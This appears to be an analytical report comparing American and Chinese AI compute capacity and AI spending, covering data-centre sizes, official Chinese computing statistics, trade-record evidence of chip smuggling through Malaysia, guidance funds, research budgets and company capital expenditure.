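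Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, which is about 3.4-fold a year. The record for the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, so the two grew at almost the same rate. Whether Horinger gained on the record depends on the exact starting date:

| Starting date | Largest site in the world | Horinger | Relative gap then | Relative gap, August 2026 |
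|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 200,000 | 19,000 | 10.5 | 13.6 |
| 23 June 2025 | 300,000 | 19,000 | 15.8 | 13.6 |

A new record was set on 23 June, so moving the start date by 12 days changes the result from a widening gap to a narrowing one. Data centres grow one building at a time, and Horinger had only one operating building in June 2025, so a growth rate based on so few buildings is weak evidence of a trend.

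The result also depends on the unit. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The original Colossus, in Tennessee, needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Horinger has about 57% as much power as Colossus had then, but only about 40% as much computing capacity. Comparing the sites in megawatts makes the gap look smaller than it is, because Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per unit of electricity.

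Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, not Horinger, is the largest Chinese site on Epoch AI's list. It had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, or 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. The gap between the two countries' largest listed sites is therefore about 8-fold, compared with nearly 14-fold between Colossus 2 and Horinger. China may have larger sites that outside analysts have not found.

Neither comparison measures national compute, because China could add dozens of medium-sized sites without changing the size of its largest one. Horinger's capacity is less than 5% of the 1.8 million H100e implied by the parts of ChinaTalk's estimate for mainland China at the end of 2025. A large site matters mainly for training, because a developer can connect more chips there for a single run. However, Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread some future runs over several sites as power becomes scarce.

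A country's developers may also be able to use a larger site abroad than any at home. The Malaysian site at Nusajaya had more than twice Zhangbei's capacity in January 2026, and Epoch AI lists no user for it. If a Chinese company rented most of it, that company would have more compute there than at any listed site in China. But developers may share a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, alongside its owner, so each may get much less than the site's full capacity.

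## How do official statistics differ from outside estimates?

China's official total for AI computing power is close to the best outside count of the chips inside the country. At the end of 2025, the official figure was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, compared with roughly 1.8 million in the mainland portion of ChinaTalk's count. Official growth rates are harder to trust, because some of the recorded rise may come from counting compute that officials had previously missed. The United States publishes no comparable total. Outside analysts use trade records to fill such gaps, but these can also conflict. China recorded server imports from Malaysia worth six times the server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

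### What China counts

Chinese officials divide computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing, according to *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Intelligent computing is the category that matters for AI. A glossary from the Beijing city government defines an intelligent computing centre as one whose servers use graphics processors or similar chips. The main uses it lists include AI training and inference, data mining and storage, so the official total for intelligent computing may include machines that do little AI work.

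A region's total computing power includes more than AI compute, which official figures report as "intelligent" computing power. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives the province a total of 88.3 EFLOPS, of which 65.5 are intelligent, so using the total would overstate its AI capacity by about a third.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announces the totals at press conferences, and the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, announces them in speeches and an annual report. The administration also runs a yearly survey of computing and data resources. Its survey rules (2025) require national laboratories, banks, central state-owned companies and many other firms to report their computing capacity. Most must also report what share of their servers is for AI. The survey leaves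 out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

A yearly survey alone can't supply totals for March and June, so officials must also use other data, including data from a national monitoring platform. In March 2026 the platform was connected to 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS (CGTN, 2026). Figures for the remaining quarter or so must come from reports or estimates.

CGTN labels the March total as FP16 (16-bit arithmetic), and the ministry used the same format for June. Older official figures aren't comparable. A Chinese government plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, intelligent computing. The ministry reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for March 2025. The plan probably used 32-bit arithmetic, in which an H100's standard rating is about a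 fifteenth of its 16-bit rating. Joining the two series would show a sevenfold jump, much of it due to the change of format.

### One expansion, two growth rates

Within the newer series, the totals are as follows:

| End of | Announced by | EFLOPS | Growth factor since the previous date, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Industry ministry | 748 | |
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 1.2 |
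| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 4.1 |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 1.8 |

The June 2025 figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), a report on a computing conference, and the December figure from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The March 2026 total comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the June 2026 total from Xinhua (2026).

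There is also a second figure for June 2026. Hu Jianbo, the head of a national data institute, put the total at 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). He described this as a rise of 50.9% since the end of 2025, while the ministry described its own figure as a rise of 177% on the year. Someone who read both announcements might conclude that growth had collapsed, but they cover different periods:

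2,185 / 788 = 2.77, or up 177% in twelve months

2,400 / 1,590 = 1.51, or up 50.9% in six months

If Hu's rate held for another six months, the yearly rise would be 128%. The ministry's total rose only 37% in six months, or 89% a year at that pace. The 177% figure is higher than both because it includes the second half of 2025, when the official total doubled.

Whether the build-out is slowing also depends on which June total is used. China added 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it added 595 by the ministry's total, a clear slowdown, or 810 by Hu's, slightly more than in the previous half. The 215 EFLOPS difference is more than twice the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Hu spoke more than a month after the ministry and may have had later returns from data centres, or the two bodies may count different sites.

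By either total, China's official compute figures grew more slowly over the year than world AI compute, which has risen 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If world compute has kept growing at that rate, the official figures imply that the share located in China is falling.

### How much of the rise is better coverage?

The total doubled in the second half of 2025, much faster than its 5% growth in the previous quarter or its growth of 16% to 18% a quarter afterwards. A switch from one agency's count to another's does not explain the jump. According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), the head of the National Data Administration gave a total of 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS) in August 2025, almost the same as the ministry's 788 EFLOPS for June.

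Some of the reported growth may be existing compute that officials had not counted before. By the end of 2025 the national platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities, and the ministry says it has since built an automated monitoring system. Connecting a data centre to the platform would raise the total only if officials had previously missed it or underestimated its compute. Reports of the ministry's July 2026 briefing mention no change in coverage. But the 177% increase exactly matches the rise from the original figure of 788, so the ministry did not revise its starting figure, and any newly discovered compute would count as growth.

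ChinaTalk's estimates can be used to test the official rise of 802 EFLOPS in six months, which is equivalent to about 811,000 H100s. It estimates that mainland China had acquired 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. About 600,000 of these were foreign chips that companies had mostly bought legally by April 2025 or that smugglers had brought in before 2025, so at most 1.2 million H100e could have arrived in the second half of the year. That maximum includes every Chinese-made chip in the count and every chip smuggled during 2025, and the official rise would require two-thirds of it. Deliveries were probably less concentrated than that, although the official rise may also include chips that data centres had bought earlier and switched on in those six months.

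The list of AI clusters described in the previous section also suggests that the official June 2025 total was too low. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses a version of the list in which Chinese clusters had 359 EFLOPS in July 2025, nearly half of the ministry's national figure. Epoch AI estimates that the list captures only about a fifth of China's compute, which would put the true total at about 1,800 EFLOPS. That seems too high compared with ChinaTalk's count, so the list probably covers more than a fifth, but the official figure could still have been well below the true total.

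There is also evidence of real construction. China Daily (2026) reports that computing power in Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, nearly tripled in 2025 to more than 150 EFLOPS. Investment in computing facilities there exceeded 22bn yuan (about $3.1bn). If Guizhou's figures are in 16-bit arithmetic, the province added roughly 100,000 H100e at about $31,000 each. That is within the range of H100 prices, so the spending was large enough to make much of the reported growth plausible.

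National counts of racks, the cabinets that hold servers, are less helpful. The number of racks rose 27%, from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 13.73 million in December, while intelligent computing capacity doubled. The two can grow at different rates because newer chips put more computing power in each rack and many racks hold ordinary servers.

Better coverage could change the growth rate a great deal. If half of the 802 EFLOPS already existed in June 2025, the true starting figure would be 1,189 EFLOPS, and growth over the following year would be 84% instead of 177%. Growth rates measured from December 2025 avoid the suspicious jump, although coverage may have kept improving after that.

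### Converting the total to H100-equivalents

Dividing the official total for the end of 2025 by the H100's 16-bit rating of 0.989 PFLOPS gives:

1,590,000 PFLOPS / 0.989 PFLOPS ≈ 1.61 million H100e

This would be about 8% of the world total at the time. The ministry's figure for June 2026 becomes 2.2 million H100e, and Hu's becomes 2.4 million.

The official figure for December is 11% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million. This closeness is encouraging because the two counts use different evidence. Officials rely at least partly on reports from data centre operators, while ChinaTalk mainly estimated how many chips manufacturers and smugglers had supplied. We would also expect the official figure to be lower if some chips were still in warehouses.

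But ChinaTalk's range for the same chips is about 1.1 million to 3.0 million H100e, so many different official totals would have appeared to agree with it. The match also doesn't show whether officials count smuggled chips. Excluding smuggled chips lowers ChinaTalk's figure to 1.36 million, which puts the official total 18% above it instead of 11% below.

Number formats add to the uncertainty. The official series uses 16-bit ratings, while H100-equivalents normally use 8-bit ones. This makes no difference for an H100 or an H20, but it may for Chinese chips whose 8-bit ratings are uncertain. Nvidia also advertises speeds for calculations that skip certain zeros, a feature called sparsity, which are double the ordinary ratings. If data centres reported those speeds, the official total would be too high.

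Other errors would affect both counts in the same direction, because both use rated speeds and include idle chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI infrastructure, finds that use varies widely between computing centres and singles out those built by local governments or state-owned investors.

The official utilisation rate was 71.4% in June 2026. The Beijing glossary defines this rate as the share of racks in use, so a rack full of idle chips counts as used. The rate is therefore compatible with ChinaTalk's assumption that only 10% to 30% of chips are running at a given moment. The national platform could allocate only 110,000 PFLOPS to users at the end of 2025, about 7% of the total, though owners can use their own chips without going through the platform.

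A national total also combines sites with very different uses. CAICT considers clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips necessary for training large foundation models, while much smaller centres are enough for adapting or running them. China had 52 sites above that size in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), but the national total also includes many smaller ones.

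### The missing American total

No US agency publishes a figure for computing capacity equivalent to China's 1,590 EFLOPS. Even Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's list of clusters when they needed capacity data. When CAICT wanted to compare markets for AI computing services, it found no statistical definition of them outside China, so it used spending on AI servers instead.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on evidence such as company filings. These give spending in dollars, so analysts must estimate how much went on AI chips and what the chips cost. The filings also cover whole companies, including data centres abroad. China's official total avoids these steps, but it comes without a list of sites or chips outsiders could check.

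Comparing official statistics with outside estimates can be misleading when they differ in coverage. The US clusters on Epoch AI's list totaled 1,401 EFLOPS in July 2025, but the list covers only a small part of the country's compute. China's official figure for December, 1,590 EFLOPS, is meant to cover the whole country. Comparing the two would give the false impression that China had overtaken the United States.

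### Why Chinese machines disappeared from the TOP500

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. To enter, an owner runs a standard test, which solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submits the result. In November 2019 the list had 228 Chinese systems and 117 American ones. By late 2024 the number of Chinese systems had fallen by more than two-thirds.

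The US government placed several Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers under export restrictions in 2019 and 2021, and Chinese owners largely stopped submitting new machines to the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. This is usually explained as a fear that a high ranking might attract further restrictions. Two Chinese systems, the new Sunway and Tianhe-3, reportedly passed a billion billion 64-bit operations per second in 2021, but neither appeared on the list. As other countries added faster machines, older Chinese ones dropped off the list, although China had not scrapped them.

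The ranking has never been a good measure of AI capacity, because it tests performance in a number format that AI developers rarely need, and because large technology companies enter few of their AI clusters. But it does show that when entry is voluntary, a country that becomes more secretive can appear to be declining.

The list of AI clusters may have a milder form of the same problem. It shows China and the United States with nearly equal computing power in January 2020, at 7.4 and 7.3 EFLOPS. By July 2025 the United States had 3.9 times as much as China. Estimates from chip sales also show a large American lead, so most of this change is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because Chinese companies may have disclosed fewer of their newer clusters.

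### Servers from Malaysia

Mirror statistics are two countries' records of the same trade, one as exports and the other as imports. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3bn of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so a smuggler has good reason to hide such a shipment when it leaves Malaysia. The buyer has less reason to hide it on arrival, because those rules are not Chinese law. A seizure at Kuala Lumpur's airport shows how the export record can be inaccurate. According to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about $13m, that the shipper had declared as computer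 parts.

At the same price per server, the $3.2bn gap would represent about 17,700 servers. If each server held eight chips, a common design, that would be about 142,000 chips, or 30% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. The gap is therefore a plausible size for one important smuggling route.

Documented cases account for very little of the gap. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4m in total, about as much as the single seizure in Kuala Lumpur and less than half a percent of the gap. C4ADS considers its total far too low because it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

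Mirror statistics can also differ for innocent reasons. Countries usually value exports at the border they leave from, but add insurance and freight to the value of imports. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* follows this practice. If these costs added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6bn would become $0.66bn in Chinese records, still far below $3.8bn. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January can't explain much of a two-year gap either.

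Differences in product codes can be much larger. Trade between Taiwan and the United States from January to July 2025 gives an example, from monthly data that Federal Reserve staff compiled:

| Product code | US record of imports ($bn) | Taiwan's record of exports ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50: servers and other processing units | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80: other computer units | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30: computer parts | 23.0 | 9.6 |
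| All three | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The Taiwanese and US totals differ by less than 4%, but in one category Taiwan recorded nearly four times as much as the United States. The two customs services evidently put many of the same goods under different codes. A gap in the figures for servers alone could likewise shrink or disappear once analysts add parts and other units. If Malaysia recorded its missing servers as parts, the cause could be an honest difference in classification or a false declaration like the one in Kuala Lumpur.

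The strongest innocent explanation is that the two countries may be recording different things. International guidelines recommend that importers record where goods were made and exporters record their last known destination. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a company in Shanghai. China correctly records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia correctly records an export to Singapore.

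Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that the server makers Wiwynn and Super Micro have factories in the state of Johor, and that Super Micro's can produce up to 5,000 racks of servers a month. At the price of the servers seized in Kuala Lumpur, the unexplained $3.2bn equals an average of only about 740 servers a month. Many of the servers in the trade figures may also have no restricted chips, since the product codes don't separate them from those that do.

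Malaysia's records of exports to Singapore and Hong Kong could help distinguish resale from smuggling. If the Malaysian-made servers in those records match the servers that China records as Malaysian, resale is the better explanation. If they fall far short, unrecorded shipments become more likely. Even then, analysts would need evidence about the servers' contents before adding the missing billions to China's stock of AI chips.

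## How do AI spending figures compare across countries?

The United States outspends China on nearly every measure of AI finance, by a factor that ranges from about 5 to more than 20 depending on the measure. In 2025, private investors put 23 times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. The capital expenditure (capex) of the largest American technology companies was about seven times that of their Chinese counterparts. Public research may be an exception, since the two governments probably spent similar amounts on it in the late 2010s.

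Private investment is a particularly incomplete measure of AI spending in China. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists four sources of money: spending by companies, the government budget, loans from state-dominated banks, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. Private investment figures cover only part of the last source.

### Private investment

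The ratio of 23 comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9bn in the United States and $12.4bn in China. The data provider, Quid, counts private financing, such as venture capital and private equity rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5m since 2013.

The figures leave out acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings, which together made up about 40% of the world's $582bn of corporate AI investment that year. They also leave out government-backed funds and what established companies spend on their own AI. ByteDance's capital spending in 2025 was about $25bn, twice the recorded private AI investment in all of China, but none of it appears in Quid's total. ByteDance had little need for venture investors because it made a profit of roughly $50bn that year, according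 to The Straits Times. Google's and Microsoft's own spending is also missing from the American total.

Other databases also show a very large American lead. For venture capital alone, the Chinese investment bank CICC gives $175bn for the United States and $6bn for China, a ratio of 29. The Chinese figure is so small that rounding it to the nearest billion could alone shift the ratio to anywhere from 27 to 32.

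Stanford HAI also reports growth since 2024, from which we can calculate the earlier levels:

| | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | Growth | US level ÷ this level, 2024 | US level ÷ this level, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 109.9 | 285.9 | 160.2% | 1 | 1 |
| China | 9.4 | 12.4 | 32.2% | 11.7 | 23.0 |
| Europe | 19.5 | 20.9 | 7.2% | 5.6 | 13.7 |

China fell further behind the United States, as the relative gap nearly doubled in a year and the absolute gap grew from $100bn to $273bn. China gained on Europe, however, and would pass it in about two and a half years at these growth rates.

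A few very large deals widened the gap, but they don't explain most of it. Anthropic's $13bn round in September 2025 was larger than China's total for the year, and OpenAI's $40bn round was more than three times that total. Without those two deals, the ratio would still be 19 to 1.

Even within a single database, the ratio of American to Chinese AI investment varies with the period and the definition of AI. Since 2013, American companies have attracted $757bn and Chinese companies $132bn, a ratio of 5.7. The ratio for the years from 2013 through 2024 was 3.9. For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, American investment in 2025 was $163.6bn and Chinese investment was $1.5bn, a ratio of about 110.

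China's weakness on this measure is partly due to the departure of foreign investors. Wang reports in the ChinaTalk article *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023. State-owned capital has replaced much of the foreign money, and in 2024 it supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds.

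### How guidance funds work

Much of that state money passes through government guidance funds. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) explains that a central or local government agency typically creates a fund, sets a fundraising target and contributes part of the money. Most funds aim to raise 70% to 80% of the money from outside investors. Officials call these contributions "social capital", but many of the investors are state-owned companies or banks. The fund then buys stakes in companies, pays for projects such as factories, or invests in other funds.

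Stanford HAI warns that private investment probably understates how much capital China directs to AI, and cites an estimate that guidance funds put $184bn into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that sum to China's private investment in 2025 would be a serious mistake, because one is a total over more than two decades and the other is a flow over one year:

| Guidance-fund money added to China's $12.4bn | Chinese total ($bn) | US private investment ÷ Chinese total |
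|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 23 |
| $7.8bn ($184bn spread evenly from 2000 to mid-2023) | 20.2 | 14 |
| $18.4bn ($184bn spread over the last ten of those years) | 30.8 | 9 |
| $184bn (the mistaken sum) | 196.4 | 1.5 |

The third row is probably more accurate than the second, because most of the funds date from after 2012. But neither average measures what the funds invested in 2025. Quid's total may also already include some of the money, since a private venture fund can invest money it raised from the state.

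### Tracing the $184bn

The estimate comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They combined two commercial databases of Chinese investments with company registration records, and identified 1,863 government funds with $912bn between them. About 73% of the money went first to other funds, so Beraja and colleagues followed each investment through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90% of the total to companies that make goods or provide services.

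A company counted as AI-related if its registered business description contained any of a list of keywords, which included machine learning and computer vision but also big data, robotics and automation. About 1.4 million Chinese companies qualified, and the funds had invested in 9,623 of them. A factory-automation company would count in full, even if AI were a small part of its work. Stanford HAI's private investment figures come from Quid's own selection of companies, so the two totals are based on different definitions of AI.

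*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, states that the $184bn went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, which would be an average of about $130,000 each. This confuses the number of registered companies with the number that received money. The actual recipients got an average of about $19m each.

The study's own totals aren't fully consistent either. In one place, Beraja and colleagues describe the $912bn as money invested, and in another as the funds' total capital, so some of it may have been unspent. They also give AI's share of investment as 23%, which would be $210bn, not $184bn. If the 23% applies only to money they could trace to companies, the traced total would be $800bn, or 88% of $912bn, slightly below the "more than 90%" they report.

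### Are guidance-fund totals overstated?

Two studies from CSET argue that the usual totals exaggerate how much guidance funds contribute. Luong and colleagues found that by early 2020 the funds had registered targets of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) but had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43% of the total target, and that much of the money raised never reached a project.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, add that most funds plan to spend their capital over as long as ten years, and that a good deal of it goes to established companies or to infrastructure such as industrial parks. They estimated the AI investment of guidance funds in 2018 in four steps:

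1. They found 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of $628bn.
2. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 had at most $209bn.
3. A large national fund for computer chips had been investing 20% of its capital each year. At that unusually fast rate, the 48 funds would have invested about $40bn in 2018.
4. If AI received about twice the share that it received in public research programmes, the result was $2bn to $8bn.

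Acharya and Arnold consider even this range generous. The range is well below the $18.4bn a year in the table above, partly because Beraja and colleagues define AI much more broadly and partly because investment grew after 2018.

CSET's objection about targets applies less to the $184bn, which Beraja and colleagues based on recorded investments. They also found that government-backed AI companies increased their software output by around 500% after the investment, faster than privately backed companies did. But the privately backed companies had started with about three times as much software and still produced more in total by 2023, so the faster growth partly reflects the government-backed companies' lower starting point.

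Newer figures also count promised money. Wang gives a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) for all guidance funds at the end of 2024, but notes that this is what investors had committed, not what they had paid in. Without the infrastructure partnerships included in that total, the funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan against targets of 10.39 trillion.

The headline size of a state fund can be much larger than the government's own contribution. Stanford HAI's timeline lists a $138bn Chinese state venture fund, launched in 2025, for AI and other advanced technologies. This appears to be the fund that Wang describes as having 100bn yuan ($14bn) of its own and aiming to attract a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime. Guidance funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years, so even the full trillion would average $7bn to $9bn a year, shared between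 AI and fields such as quantum technology and medicine. A separate national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has 60bn yuan ($8.2bn).

### Public research spending

Guidance funds buy stakes in businesses, so their investments are not research spending. Acharya and Arnold estimated what the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. They started with the finance ministry's totals for all research, then used two programmes with public project descriptions to estimate AI's share, at 1% to 3% of basic research and 3% to 10% of applied research and development. This gave $1.7bn to $5.7bn for civilian work. Adding a much rougher estimate for defence brought the total to between $2.0bn and $8.4bn.

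Acharya and Arnold cite US plans for fiscal year 2020 of nearly $1bn for civilian AI research and $4bn for defence. On these figures, American spending would be between 0.6 and 2.5 times Chinese spending, though the two countries' figures are for different years. They conclude that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States, and reject claims that it was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

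Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, found far less than Acharya and Arnold, identifying only $138m of Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that might be comparable with American spending. They counted individual projects and used the US government's definition of AI, which puts most robotics in another category. Acharya and Arnold had applied the AI share of a sample to the whole research budget.

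The $138m figure for China is a minimum. The two programmes that publish enough data for a full analysis account for only about 10% of Chinese civilian research spending, and Colvin and colleagues think the rest is too opaque for a credible national estimate. Dividing the US civilian figure by $138m would therefore compare total US spending with a small part of China's.

The city of Tianjin announced a $15bn AI fund, which commentators compared with US federal research spending. The fund was not a yearly amount, was not specifically for research and did not come from the central government. It also did not appear to represent money that had actually been paid out.

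All of these estimates are for 2018, so they are a poor guide to the current balance. A more recent forecast covers AI capex instead of research. According to Tech Wire Asia (2025), Bank of America expected $84bn to $98bn of AI capex in China in 2025, including $56bn from the government and $24bn from internet companies. If the forecast was right, company accounts miss more than half of Chinese AI capex. But the forecast probably understated spending by internet companies, since ByteDance alone spent about $25bn on capex of all kinds.

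### What the largest companies spend

Company capex is better evidence than private investment of who can build large data centres. The two overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. For example, an AI start-up may use its investors' money to rent computing power from a cloud company, which then uses the income to buy chips.

Chinese figures range from audited or published results to plans described by unnamed sources. The table converts yuan at about 6.67 to the dollar, the rate in November 2026.

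| Company | Period | Capex | In dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2025 | 79.2bn yuan | $12bn | Reported |
| Tencent | January to September 2026 | 166.1bn yuan | $25bn | Reported |
| Alibaba | April 2025 to March 2026 | 126bn yuan | $19bn | Reported |
| ByteDance | 2025 | | About $25bn | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | 2026 | | Up to $70bn | Plan, unnamed sources |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 | | Up to $725bn | Company plans |

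The four American companies plan to spend an average of about $181bn each. ByteDance would spend less than 40% of that, even at the top of its reported range.

ByteDance's figure is the least certain. In May 2026, The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion, bets big on Chinese chips* reported a plan to spend over 200bn yuan on AI infrastructure, up from 160bn. The Straits Times reported total capital spending of up to $70bn the same month. ByteDance may have raised its plans, or the larger figure may include spending on things other than AI infrastructure. In September, The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* still described the $70bn as under consideration.

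Forecasts of Tencent's 2026 spending went out of date within months. In May 2026, UDN's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) reported that the market expected Tencent to spend 90bn to 100bn yuan that year. Tencent then spent 81.4bn in the third quarter alone, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026) reports that the company expects fourth-quarter spending to stay near that level, so the total for 2026 should be about 247bn yuan, or $37bn. If ByteDance also spends close to $70bn, Capital Group's July estimate of $118bn for the large Chinese companies was too low.

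Tencent's one-year growth rate is high partly because it starts from a low base. Its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 6.3 times the 13.0bn yuan reported for the same quarter of 2025 (Tencent, 2025), but the 2025 figure was 24% lower than the one for 2024. Over the two years, Tencent's third-quarter capex grew about 2.2-fold a year.

### Which part is AI, and what does capex leave out?

Besides AI, capex pays for offices, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The Decoder calls the American companies' $725bn "AI spending", although it is their total capex. Tencent promised to spend more than 36bn yuan on AI in 2026, about 36% to 40% of the capex that analysts then expected. That share is approximate because the 36bn, as UDN describes it, covers developing AI models as well as buying servers. A comparison should use either total capex or AI spending for both countries. Comparing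 ByteDance's 200bn yuan for AI infrastructure with the Americans' total capex would give a ratio of 24, while using ByteDance's possible total capex gives about 10.

The treatment of leases can change capex figures substantially. Suppose a company signs a five-year lease for servers worth 10bn yuan. Depending on the contract and the company's definition of capex, it may record the full 10bn in the first year, about 2bn a year as it pays, or nothing because it treats the payments as ordinary rent. Payments to a cloud company are normally treated as rent, and the servers' owner, which may be in another country, records the capex. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than a third of their AI compute abroad, so comparing capex probably overstates the American lead in compute that companies can use.

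Capex figures can also leave out advance payments. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1bn yuan. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that it would have been plus 16.9bn without prepayments for compute, which implies prepayments of 86bn. Tencent counted these in operating cash flow rather than capex, so its capex of 81.4bn was less than half of what it spent on capex and compute prepayments combined. Some prepayments may become capex when equipment arrives, so adding both over several years could count the same chips twice.

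Differences in fiscal years create a smaller mismatch. Tencent's year ends in December, Alibaba's in March and Microsoft's in June. If spending doubles every year, a twelve-month total is about 19% higher when the period starts three months later, and about 41% higher when it starts six months later. Adding Alibaba's 126bn yuan to Tencent's figure for 2025 therefore makes Chinese spending in that calendar year look slightly too high. Adding up quarterly figures by calendar year solves the problem.

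### Exchange rates and purchasing power

All these comparisons convert yuan into dollars at market exchange rates. Those rates are right for goods that Chinese companies must buy abroad in dollars, but they don't account for lower prices inside China. A purchasing-power-parity (PPP) rate does, because it is set so that the same goods and services cost the same in both countries. The Straits Times notes that data centres are much cheaper to build in China, and quotes an analyst who thinks the spending gap with American companies is narrower after adjusting for local costs.

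Neither market exchange rates nor purchasing power parity rates suit a whole AI budget. An imported chip costs roughly the world price wherever the buyer is, while construction, electricity and most salaries depend on local prices. For example, a hypothetical Chinese company with a budget of 100bn yuan spends 60bn on imported chips and equipment and 40bn on buildings, staff and electricity. We assume that buildings, staff and electricity cost half as much in China as in the United States.

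| Part of the budget | Yuan | Dollars at the market rate | Cost of the same things in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips and equipment | 60bn | $9bn | $9bn |
| Buildings, staff and electricity | 40bn | $6bn | $12bn |
| Total | 100bn | $15bn | $21bn |

The market rate gives $15bn, which is too low. Doubling the whole budget, as a PPP rate would under these assumptions, gives $30bn, which is too high because the company can't buy imported chips at half price. The correct adjustment is:

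multiplier = imported share + (1 − imported share) × (US price / Chinese price)

With an imported share of 60%, the multiplier is 0.6 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.4. If it applied to all Chinese companies' capex in 2026, adjusting for local prices would shrink the American lead from 6.7-fold to 4.8-fold. The lead would be 5.6-fold if the imported share were 80%, and 4.2-fold if it were 40%.

Chinese-made chips don't fit either part of the calculation. UDN reports that 70% of the chips in Alibaba's investment plan are Chinese. Companies pay for them in yuan, but an ordinary PPP rate is based on the prices of things like food and housing, so it doesn't reflect how much computing power a yuan buys. Comparing chips by computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, is better. How to convert salaries is also uncertain, because companies compete internationally for the best researchers and may have to pay them close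 to world rates.

Changes in the exchange rate can look like growth in spending. Wang converts at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, while The Business Times' figures from November 2026 imply a rate of about 6.67. The same spending in yuan is worth 8% more dollars at the newer rate. Capital Group's dollar figures show Chinese capex rising only 11% relative to American capex between 2025 and 2026, so currency movements could account for part of that gain. Calculating Chinese growth in yuan removes this effect.

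Spending can also rise because prices do. The Decoder attributes ByteDance's larger budget partly to more expensive memory chips, so the company's planned 25% increase in spending would buy less than 25% more equipment.

### Money pledged and money spent in Europe

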